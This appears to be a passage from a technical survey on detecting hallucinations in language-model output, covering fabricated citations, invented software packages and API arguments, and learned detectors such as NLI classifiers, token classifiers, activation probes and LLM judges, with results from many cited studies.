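Limiting the publication years reduced the share of citations that led to a real paper more than any other single constraint. At most 2.6% of the models' citations fell outside the requested range, but very few led to a real paper. Checking only the form of the references would have missed this. All the ranges ended in 2025 and typically covered about five years, which restricted the models to recent work that they probably knew least about.

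The non-disclosure instruction had a smaller effect, and part of it may come from the lookup itself. Models often left out the DOI under this instruction, and the share of Llama's citations with a DOI fell by 11.4 percentage points. Without a DOI, the program has one fewer way to find a paper, so it may have labelled some real papers "unresolved" instead of "existing".

### Why unresolved citations need a second method

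In the hand check of 100 citations described in the first section, the program's "existing" labels had a precision of 0.97 and its "fabricated" labels 0.88. Its "unresolved" labels had a precision of only 0.43, because the researchers could determine whether 20 of the 35 citations with that label existed by searching Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer science index. Sixteen of the 20 were fabricated and four existed.

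These proportions matter because the unresolved group was so large. Zhao and colleagues estimated that if all the unresolved citations split the same way as the 35 they had checked, the share of fabricated citations across models and instructions would rise from 16–55% to 33–75%. The estimate is rough because it applies one small sample to all four models.

Moving the thresholds won't resolve the remaining cases. Suppose a response correctly cites a 2021 preprint that a journal published in 2023, and the databases return only the journal version. The title and authors match but the year and venue don't, so the score is about 0.80. The Keller reference has the same score, so no threshold can separate the two. Comparing individual fields can help, because invented authors are much stronger evidence of a hallucination than a later publication date. A second method therefore has to examine which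 fields disagree and why, or search in more places. A person or a language model can do this. Another option is a classifier trained on lookup results, such as Naser's, which a later section covers.

### Using a language model to parse or judge

Several tools from 2026 combine a database lookup with a language model, and they differ in how much of the decision they give to the model.

*Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool on the AtomGPT website in which the model only splits the reference into fields. Ordinary code then searches Semantic Scholar and computes a score out of 100, with 60% of the weight on the title, 25% on the authors and 15% on the venue. A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 means "partial", and anything lower means "likely hallucinated". The Keller reference would score 75, which is "partial".

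They tested the tool on 100 fabricated references that the company GPTZero had found in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The tool labelled 66 of them "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". Titles were a poor guide, since their similarity to the best match averaged 62 overall and 94 in the "partial" group. Author similarity averaged only 8. Mismatched author names reveal most of the fabrications, but the formula gives authors less than half the weight of the title.

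The tool also has a loophole. When the model fails to extract a reference's authors or venue, the code uses the title score in place of the missing one. If the model missed the Keller reference's authors, the score would rise from 75 to 100 and the tool would verify it. Four of the six missed fabrications had at least one missing field and would have fallen to "partial" if missing fields counted as zero. That rule would also penalise sound references that the model had parsed badly. Parsing can also vary between runs, so the same reference may get different labels.

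Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, let the model judge as well as parse, but only when rules can't decide. Their tool, CiteTracer, sorts references into 12 codes:

- Three codes are for real references: exact matches, differences in formatting, and author lists shortened with "et al."
- Six are for hallucinated references, according to which field is wrong: title, authors, venue, year, identifier, or a minor detail such as the page numbers.
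- Three form a "potential" class, for variants of an author's name (Kate for Katherine), non-academic sources such as blog posts, and minor details that no database records.

CiteTracer searches a store of earlier results, then any links in the reference, then eight databases and finally the web. It stops as soon as it can classify the reference as real. Code compares the fields and accepts the reference if some record matches all of them. These rules classified 61.7% of the references in the main test without a language model, and 34.7% passed to model-based judges, each with instructions for one class. When Li and colleagues replaced these judges with a single general one, the F-score (which combines precision and recall) for the "potential" class fell from 95.8 to 20.8. The Keller reference would get the code for wrong authors, because the tool's instructions treat any surname missing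 from the record as a hallucination.

Li and colleagues built their main test by altering real references, and its labels depend partly on what the databases contain. An invented volume number is labelled "hallucinated" if a database has the correct one and "potential" if none does, though it is equally false in both cases. The test therefore measures whether a tool's labels match the available evidence, which is a reasonable aim, but it favours a tool that searches the same databases.

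*CiteAudit*, by Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), uses a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to make the final decision from search results. The model has to follow written rules without using information recalled from training. The title must match word for word, apart from punctuation and similar details. Author order doesn't matter, and the year may differ by up to two if a preprint later appeared in a journal. The 2021 preprint would pass under these rules, and the Keller reference would fail because no surname matches. The tool has no "unresolved" label, so it labels a reference fake if it can't find a match.

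The table gives the results of all three tools, counting only firm verdicts of "hallucinated" or "fake":

| Test set | Hallucinated references flagged | Sound references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neralla and colleagues, accepted papers | 66 of 100 | none tested |
| Li and colleagues, altered references | 1,154 of 1,156 | 34 of 1,023 |
| Li and colleagues, rejected submissions | 929 of 957 | none tested |
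| Shi and colleagues, altered references | 2,428 of 2,500 | 136 of 3,586 |
| Shi and colleagues, real manuscripts | 444 of 467 | 149 of 2,889 |

Two of the five tests contain no valid references, so they measure only recall. Neralla and colleagues acknowledge that a tool that flagged every reference would get a perfect score on their test.

In Shi and colleagues' tests, CiteTracer's precision fell from 0.95 on the altered references to 0.75 on the real manuscripts. Much of this drop came from the share of fake references, which was 41% in the first set and 14% in the second. Even with unchanged error rates, precision would have fallen to about 0.81. Hallucinations are rarer still in most reference lists. At the rate of 10 in 1,000 given in the first section, a tool with CiteTracer's error rates on altered references would flag all 10 hallucinations and about 33 correct references.

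Shi and colleagues also tested general-purpose models. On the set with altered references, GPT-5.2 was nearly as accurate as their tool (96.5% against 96.6%) and wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 sound references. On the real manuscripts, every general-purpose model did much worse than the tool, and GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 sound references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 3,364 sound references in the first set and 756 in the second. Shi and colleagues consider the results on the two sets consistent, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. When they tried such models through web interfaces, the models didn't reliably search even when told to.

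Newer models may be better at spotting fabricated citations. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, planted 10 nonexistent works among 100 citations from student dissertations. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 10 and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged 9. But the pilot is very small, and the paper doesn't report how many sound citations the models flagged.

### Sound references that a lookup cannot find

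The developers of these three tools tested them on data that they had mostly chosen or built themselves. An independent test of five other tools gave much worse results. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, took 104 references from three documents and verified each by hand. They found 33 with problems and 71 that were sound:

| Tool | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
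|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Even the tool with the fewest false alarms flagged 28% of the sound references. The sample is small, and most of the problem references came from one document. Still, CheckIfExist raised 34 false alarms, and Neralla and colleagues describe its design as nearly identical to that of their own tool. Nobody has measured their tool's precision, and it may raise many false alarms too.

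Badalova and Mayr blame extraction errors, incomplete records and gaps in the databases. Extraction errors can make a sound reference look like the Keller reference. When Li and colleagues parsed references with rules alone, they got the author field right 85.6% of the time, and adding a language model raised this to 98.2%.

A work that the database lacks looks the same as a work that doesn't exist, and better parsing doesn't fix this. Zhao and colleagues say that preprints, workshop papers and articles in regional journals are likely to be missing. Technical reports and software pages are often missing too. A temporary failure can have the same effect. For example, if Semantic Scholar limits the number of requests and returns nothing, the AtomGPT tool gives the reference a score of zero.

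İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, shows how misleading the resulting totals can be. İlter looked up 5,514 citations from 50 survey papers about AI and classed 939 of them, or 17.0%, as "phantoms". But the paper attributes 737 of these to text that the program garbled while reading the PDFs. Another 154 had a DOI that didn't resolve, including 33 that the program had probably cut short. That leaves 48 citations with no plausible match, or 0.9% of the total, and some of those may simply be missing from the databases. İlter later retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

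*LLM hallucinations in the wild* deals with the problem by measuring the lookup's error. Its first title search failed to match 4.9% of 111 million references. Most of these can't be hallucinations, because references also failed to match before language models were in use. After further cleaning and searching, the share left unmatched was fairly stable until late 2022. The researchers treated this level as ordinary error and counted only the excess over it. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, a preprint server used mainly in physics and computing, and 1.91% on SSRN, a similar server for the social sciences. This method is sensible for estimating a rate, but it can't label any single citation as hallucinated.

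Labelling an individual citation still requires a wider search. *Testing Our Foundations* passed references without a credible match to a second reviewer, who searched databases, publishers' pages, DOIs and the general web. This is slow, but an accusation of fabrication can damage an author's reputation. Li and colleagues also recommend a manual check before any editorial decision.

Databases can also contain entries for works that don't exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), by the team that built HalluCiteChecker, found a nonexistent paper with its own entry in Google Scholar. A lookup there would confirm the false reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* accepts a reference if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title, so an invented title could pass once enough authors had copied it. *CiteAudit*'s rules avoid this by rejecting matches whose only evidence is another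 paper's reference list.

### Whether the cited work supports the sentence

A correct reference to a real work can still fail to support the claim it is cited for. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, examined 4,863 citations by AI agents that could search biomedical databases while answering research questions. Of these citations, 0.7% didn't lead to a real paper. Of the rest, 15.9% led to a paper that didn't support the claim, according to an LLM judge. The figure was 10.6% with a judge from a different model family, and medical experts have not yet checked either result. Even at the lower figure, unsupported citations were about 15 times as common as nonexistent ones. When agents have search tools, looking up their citations may therefore catch only a small share of the bad ones.

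In one of Jeong's examples, an agent wrote that a vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The identifier was real but belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the agent named the correct trial, so the claim counts as factually correct but unfaithful to the source it cites. If the agent had also given the trial's title and authors, a program could have compared them with the PubMed record and found the mismatch. With only an identifier, a person or a model has to read the cited paper to find it.

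*RefVerifier* uses a language model to do this reading. By default, the model receives the cited paper's full text, picks out the relevant passages and returns one of four verdicts: "supported", "partially supported", "not supported" or "not enough information". "Not supported" requires evidence against the claim. The eye study contains none, so it would presumably get "not enough information", which the tool also returns when it can't decide. Someone checking faithfulness would want to separate these cases, because a paper that never mentions the claim clearly fails to support it.

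Verdicts on support are also harder to check, because people and models often disagree about them. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers agreed with an LLM evaluator 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. Agreement rose to 81% without one system whose claims the researchers often found confusing. By comparison, Zhao and colleagues agreed with their program's verdict on 60 (92%) of the 65 citations it had labelled "existing" or "fabricated", although the two teams chose their cases differently.

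## Analysing and running the programs in a response

Deciding whether a cited paper supports a claim usually takes a reader, but ordinary software can test much of what a model assumes when it writes code. Programming languages have strict grammars, public registries list the available packages, libraries define their functions precisely, and a labeller can run the finished program. Suppose a user asks for the average price in a sales file, ignoring empty rows, and a model writes:

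```python
import pandas as pd

sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv", skip_empty=True)
print(sales["price"].mean())
```

pandas is a real Python library for working with tables, and `read_csv` is its real function for loading a file. But `read_csv` has no argument called `skip_empty`. The model invented it (the real one is `skip_blank_lines`). Four checks, from the cheapest to the most expensive, give these results:

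| Check | What it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the code | the grammar of the language | passes |
| Look up its packages | a package registry | passes, because pandas exists |
| Compare its calls with library definitions | a list of each function's arguments | flags `skip_empty` |
| Run it | pandas, a sales file and a safe place to run code | stops with an error about `skip_empty` |

### Parsing the code

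A parser tests whether a text follows the rules of a programming language, for example whether every bracket closes. It rarely finds errors in code from language models. Tian, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CodeHalu*, found an average syntax error rate of about 0.2% in 105,958 programs from 16 models. But Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, found rates of up to 15.6% for Claude 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, most often because the responses mixed code with explanations in ordinary language.

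A parse may therefore fail just because a program extracted the code badly, so "unresolved" is usually a better label than "hallucinated". Parsing still has to come first because it produces the list of imports and function calls that the next two checks use.

### Looking up packages in a registry

Developers share code as packages, which other people install from a registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If models keep recommending a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and publish malware under it. This risk is the main reason researchers have studied invented packages closely.

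Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript programs, and compared the packages the models recommended with lists from the two languages' package registries. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% were not on the lists. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. When Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 of the prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names came back every time.

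Checking a package name against a list is trivial, but getting the right name is harder because an import statement names a module, and the package that contains the module may have a different name. For example, `import yaml` loads a module from the package PyYAML. Spracklen and colleagues therefore ignored import statements. They took names from install commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output, and also asked each model which packages its code required and which ones the original task would need. A model may well list a package that its code never uses, so the resulting rates describe what models recommend when asked, not the share of programs that contain an invented package.

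Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models and took names from install commands and import statements. Earlier versions of the paper compared these names with old package lists. The latest version rechecks them against the live registries, which shows how often the simpler lookup was wrong. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the simpler lookup had flagged 1,394 package mentions:

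| Result of the recheck | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 1,098 |
| Correct import whose package has a different name | 189 |
| Package already existed when the model named it | 51 |
| Name that the registry's rules would reject | 44 |
| Still undecided | 11 |
| Different spelling of a real package | 1 |

Corrections removed about a fifth of the flags, and the reductions were similar for the other four models. Most of the corrections came from a table that maps about 1,150 common import names to their packages. Rarer names are not in the table, so some correct imports probably still count as hallucinations.

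Churilov's lookup labels a name as absent only if two separate services return "not found" in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If the services disagree or a server fails, the name stays "unknown".

After these corrections, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package mentions were hallucinated, depending on the model. That is close to the average Spracklen and colleagues found for commercial models, although the comparison is rough because the two studies extracted names differently. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mention (5.0%) but the lowest per response (2.2%), mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

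Modules that come with the language cause another kind of false alarm. Python includes `math` and `json`, so they have no entry in PyPI, and a naive lookup flags them as hallucinations. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight small open models and found that counting these standard modules as hallucinations raised the apparent hallucination rate for Python by 2.8 to 9.4 percentage points, depending on how the models generated their answers.

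This error can change which method looks better. With the standard modules included, models that revised their own answers hallucinated slightly less than models that always chose the most probable token (19.0% against 19.3%). Without the standard modules, they hallucinated more (28.4% against 27.4%). Churilov looked for the same mistake in the earlier flags and found none.

The lookup must also use the registry for the program's language. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of the invented Python packages they collected were real JavaScript packages, so a check against npm would have accepted them as valid.

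### Checking function names and arguments

To find the invented argument in the example, a program has to compare the call with the library's definition of `read_csv`. *Static analysis* tools can do this without running the code. Many of them use *type stubs*, which are files that list each function's arguments and the types of value it accepts and returns. The tool looks up `read_csv`, finds no argument called `skip_empty`, and reports an error.

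Calls on variables take more work. If the next line were `sales.average("price")`, the tool would have to infer that `read_csv` returns a DataFrame, the pandas type for tables, before it could search the DataFrame definition and find that it has no `average`. This inference often fails in data analysis, where the type can change from line to line. For example, selecting one column from a DataFrame usually gives a Series, which has different functions.

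Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested how many invented library features such tools can find. They used Python code that six models (Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemma 2 2B, IBM Granite 3B and Qwen 3 8B) wrote for three benchmarks whose problems require libraries and come with tests. DS-1000 has 1,000 data science problems covering 7 libraries. ODEX has 945 problems covering 79 libraries, and the researchers used 550 of those problems. BigCodeBench has 1,140 problems covering 139 libraries. The researchers counted a response as hallucinated if running it produced one of four types of error that often point to a missing library feature.

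They compared four detectors:

- Mypy, a type checker that relies mainly on types written explicitly in the code or stubs.
- Pyright, a type checker that infers more of the types itself.
- A grammar built automatically from docstrings, the descriptions that libraries include with their functions. It accepts a library call only if the names and arguments match these descriptions.
- o3-mini, an LLM judge that had to predict whether the code would run.

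The table gives the percentage of hallucinated responses that each one flagged. "Closed" covers Claude 3 and the two GPT models, and "open" covers the other three.

| Detector | DS-1000, closed | DS-1000, open | ODEX, closed | ODEX, open | BigCodeBench, closed | BigCodeBench, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 75–85 | 39–52 | 26–71 | 30–36 | 14–24 | 27–44 |
| Mypy | 26–34 | 36–53 | 17–70 | 12–17 | 3–8 | 7–10 |
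| Grammar | 15–20 | 13–17 | 10–12 | 8–18 | 6–11 | 6–19 |
| o3-mini | 26–29 | 45–78 | 8–11 | 2–34 | 14–15 | 15–50 |

The paper's headline range for static analysis, 14–85% of hallucinations found, covers only Pyright. Mypy found as few as 3%. Pyright found more hallucinations than the judge, o3-mini, in some cases and fewer in others. On DS-1000, Pyright found 85% of Claude 3's hallucinations and o3-mini found 29%, but Pyright found only 39% of Gemma's and o3-mini found 78%.

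The detectors were also good at different errors. Mypy and the grammar did best on invented packages and imports, which a detector can find just by searching a list of names. Pyright was more useful for missing attributes and wrong types, because it can follow a value through several lines. The judge did poorly on imports, the simplest cases, but could sometimes infer how a value's type changed.

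The paper reports a precision of 1 for nearly all these results, but only 28% to 95% of the responses that Pyright flagged contained an error of any kind, so some of them can't have been hallucinated. The perfect precision makes sense only if Miranda-Pena and colleagues calculated it among responses that they already knew were hallucinated. The figures for errors of any kind give a better idea of how many false alarms to expect.

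The code came mostly from old models. Claude 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2024 or earlier, and the open models are small. According to the abstract, the models used nonexistent library features in 8.1–40% of responses, though the lowest rate in the detailed results is 5.4%. These rates don't describe current models. The detection rates varied so much from one model to another that they may not apply to current models either.

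### Flags raised for the wrong reason

A type checker can flag a hallucinated response because of something other than the hallucination. Suppose it misses the hallucinated `skip_empty` but reports an error in a correct line further down. The response gets the correct label by luck, and the flag counts towards recall.

To see how often this happened, Miranda-Pena and colleagues examined 200 hallucinated responses from each benchmark by hand. They recorded whether Mypy or Pyright had flagged the response, whether the flag identified the actual hallucination, and whether a static tool could plausibly have found it at all:

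| Benchmark | Caught | Caught for the right reason | Could be caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

On DS-1000, a third of the catches were accidental, and on ODEX nearly four fifths were. Many of the wrong flags on ODEX involved Python's `datetime` module, which contains a class that is also called `datetime`. The type checkers often confused the two. (The ODEX sample may be unusual, because Pyright alone had an average recall of about 49% on the full set for the same four models.)

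Accidental catches do little harm if the tool is only used to label whole responses, provided that it doesn't flag sound responses just as often. But they point a developer to the wrong line, and they would be bad labels for training a detector that has to locate errors.

The last column gives the upper limit that Miranda-Pena and colleagues propose for static analysis, 48.5–77%. It is based on the annotators' judgement of what a better tool could do, on which two annotators agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.72). Most of the improvement would come from tracking types through a program better, and some from better library definitions. For example, NumPy's `random.choice` accepts only a one-dimensional list, but its stubs don't specify this, so the type checkers missed the error in a call with a list of pairs.

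The grammar has further gaps. It recognises a library call by the library's name or usual abbreviation, such as `pd.`. It would probably flag `pd.read_csv(..., skip_empty=True)`, but would miss the same argument if the code imported `read_csv` directly and called it without the prefix. It also rejected the valid TensorFlow type `tf.int32`, which the docstrings don't define.

Finding errors with Pyright didn't make them much easier to repair. When o3-mini tried to fix the faulty programs using Pyright's output, the share of Claude 3's DS-1000 responses that ran rose from 73.1% to 80.3%. When o3-mini worked without any static tool, the share rose to 82.3%. On ODEX, Pyright's output gave a slight advantage (71.3% against 70.3%).

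### From an error message to a label

Running the code gives the most direct evidence. The program in the example stops with this message:

```text
TypeError: read_csv() got an unexpected keyword argument 'skip_empty'
```

A labelling program can read the error type, or better the whole message, and convert it into a label. Miranda-Pena and colleagues used four error types, and gave an example of generated code for each:

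| Error type | Generated code | What the error suggests |
|---|---|---|
| `ModuleNotFoundError` | `import numpy_indexed as npi` | invented package |
| `ImportError` | `from sklearn.externals import joblib` | invented part of a package |
| `AttributeError` | `tf.Session()` | invented function or attribute |
| `TypeError` | `pd.DataFrame(df, columns=df.columns, suffixes=('_d', '_z'))` | invented argument or wrong type |

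Of these, only the last, `suffixes`, is wrong in every installation, because it belongs to a different pandas function. `numpy_indexed` is a real package on PyPI, which the test computer presumably lacked. Older releases of scikit-learn included `sklearn.externals.joblib`, and version 1 of TensorFlow had `tf.Session`. In both of these cases, the models seem to have correctly reproduced outdated code. The labels therefore mean "does not exist in this installation", and are hard to interpret unless the labeller records which versions were installed.

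The error type alone is also an unreliable sign of hallucination. Adding a number to a piece of text raises a `TypeError`, although the code uses no invented feature. Calling a text function on an empty result raises an `AttributeError`, usually because of an ordinary bug. The rule can miss hallucinations too. Miranda-Pena and colleagues describe the faulty call to `random.choice` as an imagined feature, but it raises a `ValueError`, which isn't one of the four types. Checking the error message for phrases such as "unexpected keyword argument" would remove some of the false alarms.

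### Ordinary bugs and hallucinations

Researchers disagree about which faults in code are hallucinations. Tian and colleagues use the broadest definition, which covers any code that looks plausible but fails to run as expected or to meet the requirements. They run each program on test cases and record every crash and wrong output, along with responses that repeat endlessly or turn into gibberish. If the same kind of failure keeps appearing across several models, they treat it as a common type of hallucination.

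They sorted these failures into four groups. *Mapping* errors involve wrong data types or list positions that don't exist. *Naming* errors involve undefined variables, missing attributes and nonexistent modules. *Resource* errors occur when a program exceeds limits such as available memory, and *logic* errors produce wrong or incoherent output.

Tian and colleagues' benchmark has 8,883 samples from 699 tasks, and 17 models had average hallucination rates between 33% and 62%. These rates are a poor measure of how often models invent things, because the benchmark uses tasks that models often failed and counts any wrong answer as a hallucination. GPT-4 failed 86% of the samples in the largest logic category but only 0.6% of those that tested for nonexistent modules.

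*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines hallucination more narrowly, as an explicit conflict with the task description, the surrounding code or established knowledge. This definition excludes syntax errors, incomplete programs and mistakes in reasoning.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task about a number sequence called "tri", whose description gives tri(1) as 3. One program sets tri(1) to 1, which contradicts the description, so they call it a hallucination. Another program starts correctly but needs tri(4) to calculate tri(3), and tries to read tri(4) from a list before calculating it. This program is also wrong, but it contradicts nothing in the description, so they consider it an ordinary bug.

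Applied to these errors and the earlier example, the three definitions give different labels:

| Error | Tian and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Miranda-Pena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented argument `skip_empty` | hallucination | hallucination | hallucination |
| Wrong starting value for tri(1) | hallucination | hallucination | not a hallucination |
| Reading past the end of a list | hallucination | not a hallucination | not a hallucination |

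Liu and colleagues' definition best fits the two criteria from the first section. The invented argument fails factual correctness because it implies something false about pandas, and the wrong starting value is unfaithful to the task description. Reading past the end of a list implies nothing false about pandas or the task. But their definition is the hardest to automate, because both sequence programs would fail the same tests and someone has to work out why. Checking for the error types that Miranda-Pena and colleagues use is easy to automate, but it can't detect a wrong value that causes no error.

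### Faulty tests and unclear prompts

A test can fail even when the model did nothing wrong. Some BigCodeBench questions ask for a function that processes a "dataset". A model may reasonably write code for a pandas DataFrame, but the test supplies a NumPy array. The code then uses a DataFrame attribute that the array lacks, so Python raises an `AttributeError` and the labelling rule records an invented attribute.

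Miranda-Pena and colleagues looked for the cause of each hallucination in their hand-checked samples. The table gives the percentages that they traced to the prompt or the tests, and the last row adds them up:

| Cause | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt leaves the input unclear | 0.0 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Prompt leaves the output unclear | 1.1 | 30.3 | 26.6 |
| Test accepts only some valid solutions | 15.8 | 4.0 | 11.6 |
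| Test itself contains an error | 2.8 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Total | 19.7 | 44.9 | 52.2 |

If none of these cases are hallucinations, the labels from execution had a precision of at most about 0.80 on DS-1000, 0.55 on ODEX and 0.48 on BigCodeBench. A static tool that correctly passed sound code would also lose recall whenever a bad test caused that code to be labelled as hallucinated. The ceiling of 48.5–77% might be higher if it covered only genuine hallucinations, since the annotators counted errors caused by the tests as ones a static tool could not find.

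Miranda-Pena and colleagues repeated their analysis without the questions they had identified as unclear or faulty. The detectors' recall changed by only 0.02 on average and their ranking stayed almost the same, which is reassuring about the comparison between detectors. But the researchers removed just 3% to 8% of the questions, apparently those found in the hand-checked samples, so many flawed questions probably remained.

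Missing packages cause similar errors and are easier to fix. On a computer without pandas, the example would stop at its first line with a `ModuleNotFoundError`. A simple rule would then report pandas as an invented package and miss the argument that the model did invent. A better procedure looks up the missing package in the registry, installs it if it is real, and runs the program again.

Execution can also miss hallucinations, because Python raises these errors only when it reaches the faulty line. If the call with `skip_empty` were in code that handles a rare case, the tests might never run it. A static tool reads every line, so it could still find the call.

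### Invented packages that someone registered later

An attacker can register a package under a name that models keep inventing. Spracklen and colleagues point out that a plain registry lookup can't detect this attack, since the attacker's package is listed like any other. Running the code may not reveal the problem either, because once the package is installed, the import can succeed without a `ModuleNotFoundError`.

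Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 such names, none of which existed when a model produced them, were registered within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware. The others are harder to judge because Churilov did not inspect most of their contents and researchers sometimes reserve invented names to protect users.

A rate of about 1% hardly affects an overall hallucination rate, but these few names matter most to a user who is about to install something. Churilov therefore compares dates. If the package first appeared after the model produced its name, the label stays "hallucinated" even though a lookup now finds the package. If the dates are too close to tell which came first, the label is "unknown".

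Checking dates doesn't resolve every case. Thirteen of the npm names the models suggested already had entries, but these were empty placeholders that npm had left after removing malware. A lookup would pass all thirteen, so Churilov puts such placeholders in a separate category. A labeller who plans to run generated code should make these checks before installing its packages, because installation alone can execute an attacker's code.

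## What a learned detector measures and which errors it catches

Learned detectors can in principle catch errors that code checks miss, such as the claim that Faraday hired Davy. They differ mainly in what they take as input, which also limits the errors they can find.

### Four types of learned detector

| Type | Input | Training signal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier | a source text and one claim from the response | sentence pairs that people labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither | a probability for each of the three labels |
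| Token classifier | the source, the question and the whole response | responses with the hallucinated spans marked | a probability for each token of the response |
| Activation probe | the generating model's internal activations | labelled spans or whole responses | a probability for each token or response |
| LLM judge | a prompt with the response and often a source or reference answer | usually none for this task, since the prompt gives the rules | a label in words, sometimes with a probability |

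An *NLI (natural language inference) classifier* treats the source as a premise and the claim as a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. If the premise is that Davy hired Faraday and the hypothesis is that Faraday hired Davy, a good classifier should give contradiction a high probability. The "neither" label covers claims like the one about the Seine, which are unfaithful to the source but may be true. Later sections describe Valjakka and colleagues' test of a strict version of this method against human labels, and HALT-RAG, which uses NLI scores as features for a further classifier.

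NLI classifiers are small and fast. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, a blog post by developers of open-source software for running language models, reports a median of 18 milliseconds for this step on an ordinary processor. But some NLI models accept only short inputs. The one in *OpenHalDet* takes at most 512 tokens, so a long source would first have to be cut or searched for relevant passages.

A *token classifier* processes the source, question and response together and scores each token of the response. It flags tokens that score at least 0.8 and joins neighbouring ones into spans. In vLLM's example, a tool returns the correct dates and height of the Eiffel Tower, but the model writes that it was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. The classifier should mark "1950" and "500 meters". The classifier takes a median of 45 milliseconds, but the time grows with the length of the source, to about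 365 milliseconds for 16,000 tokens.

vLLM reports that this classifier misses nearly half of the hallucinated tokens and that a third of its flags are wrong, which gives an F-score of 0.59. The system therefore passes each flagged span to an NLI classifier and drops the flag if the source entails the span. This can remove false alarms but can't recover anything the token classifier missed, so even a perfect filter would raise the F-score only to about 0.69. The post reports no measured accuracy for the two stages together.

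An *activation probe* uses the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally for each token. The model computes these anyway, so a simple probe adds almost no computation to generating a response. But the probe needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an interface don't usually provide.

An *LLM judge* is the easiest to set up and the most expensive to run. vLLM's developers estimate that GPT-4 takes 2 to 5 seconds and costs 1 to 3 cents to judge each response, but GPT-4 is an old model and they are promoting an alternative. Judges are also not necessarily better at locating errors. KRLabs' *Architecture Research*, a set of notes by the developers of a token classifier, cites a span-level F-score on RAGTruth of 42.2 for GPT-5, compared with 58.3 for a model trained to write out the hallucinated spans.

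### From features to a label

A probe or token classifier usually ends with the same short calculation. It represents each token by a list of numbers, or *features*, $x_1, \dots, x_n$. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$z = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

This is the *logistic* form. Training adjusts the weights and the constant so that $p$ is high for tokens labelled as hallucinated and low for the rest. Suppose there are two features, with values 1.5 and 0.5, weights 2 and −1, and a constant of −1. Then $z$ is 3 − 0.5 − 1, or 1.5, and $p$ is 0.82.

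The detector flags the token if $p \geq t$, where $t$ is a threshold. It flags this token at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. Since $p$ always rises with $z$, this is the same as flagging the token when $z \geq \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$, which is 1.39 for a threshold of 0.8. A higher threshold means fewer flags here, unlike with the match scores for citations.

An NLI classifier uses a version of this formula with three outputs, and a language model uses one with an output for every token in its vocabulary. A language model used as a judge can therefore give a score if the user can see the probability of its answer. *OpenHalDet*, for example, scores a judged response as 1 minus the probability of a "true" verdict. If the judge returns only a word, the user has no threshold to adjust.

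### A probe for invented names, dates and citations

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, from September 2025, describes how to build a probe for long responses. The researchers collected about 25,000 prompts, including requests for biographies, court cases and research with citations. Five open models wrote long answers to samples of these prompts. Using web search, Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the names, dates, figures and references in each answer and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information".

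The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations, so a true but obscure detail was labelled a hallucination if the search couldn't confirm it. The labels are closer to measuring faithfulness to the web as a source text than factual correctness. They were also expensive, at about $0.70 per answer, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long answers in the main training set.

The simplest probe applies the logistic formula to the activations from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Labelled spans often contain correct words as well as the error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong. The training objective allows for this with two terms:

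$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_i a_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_s \text{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

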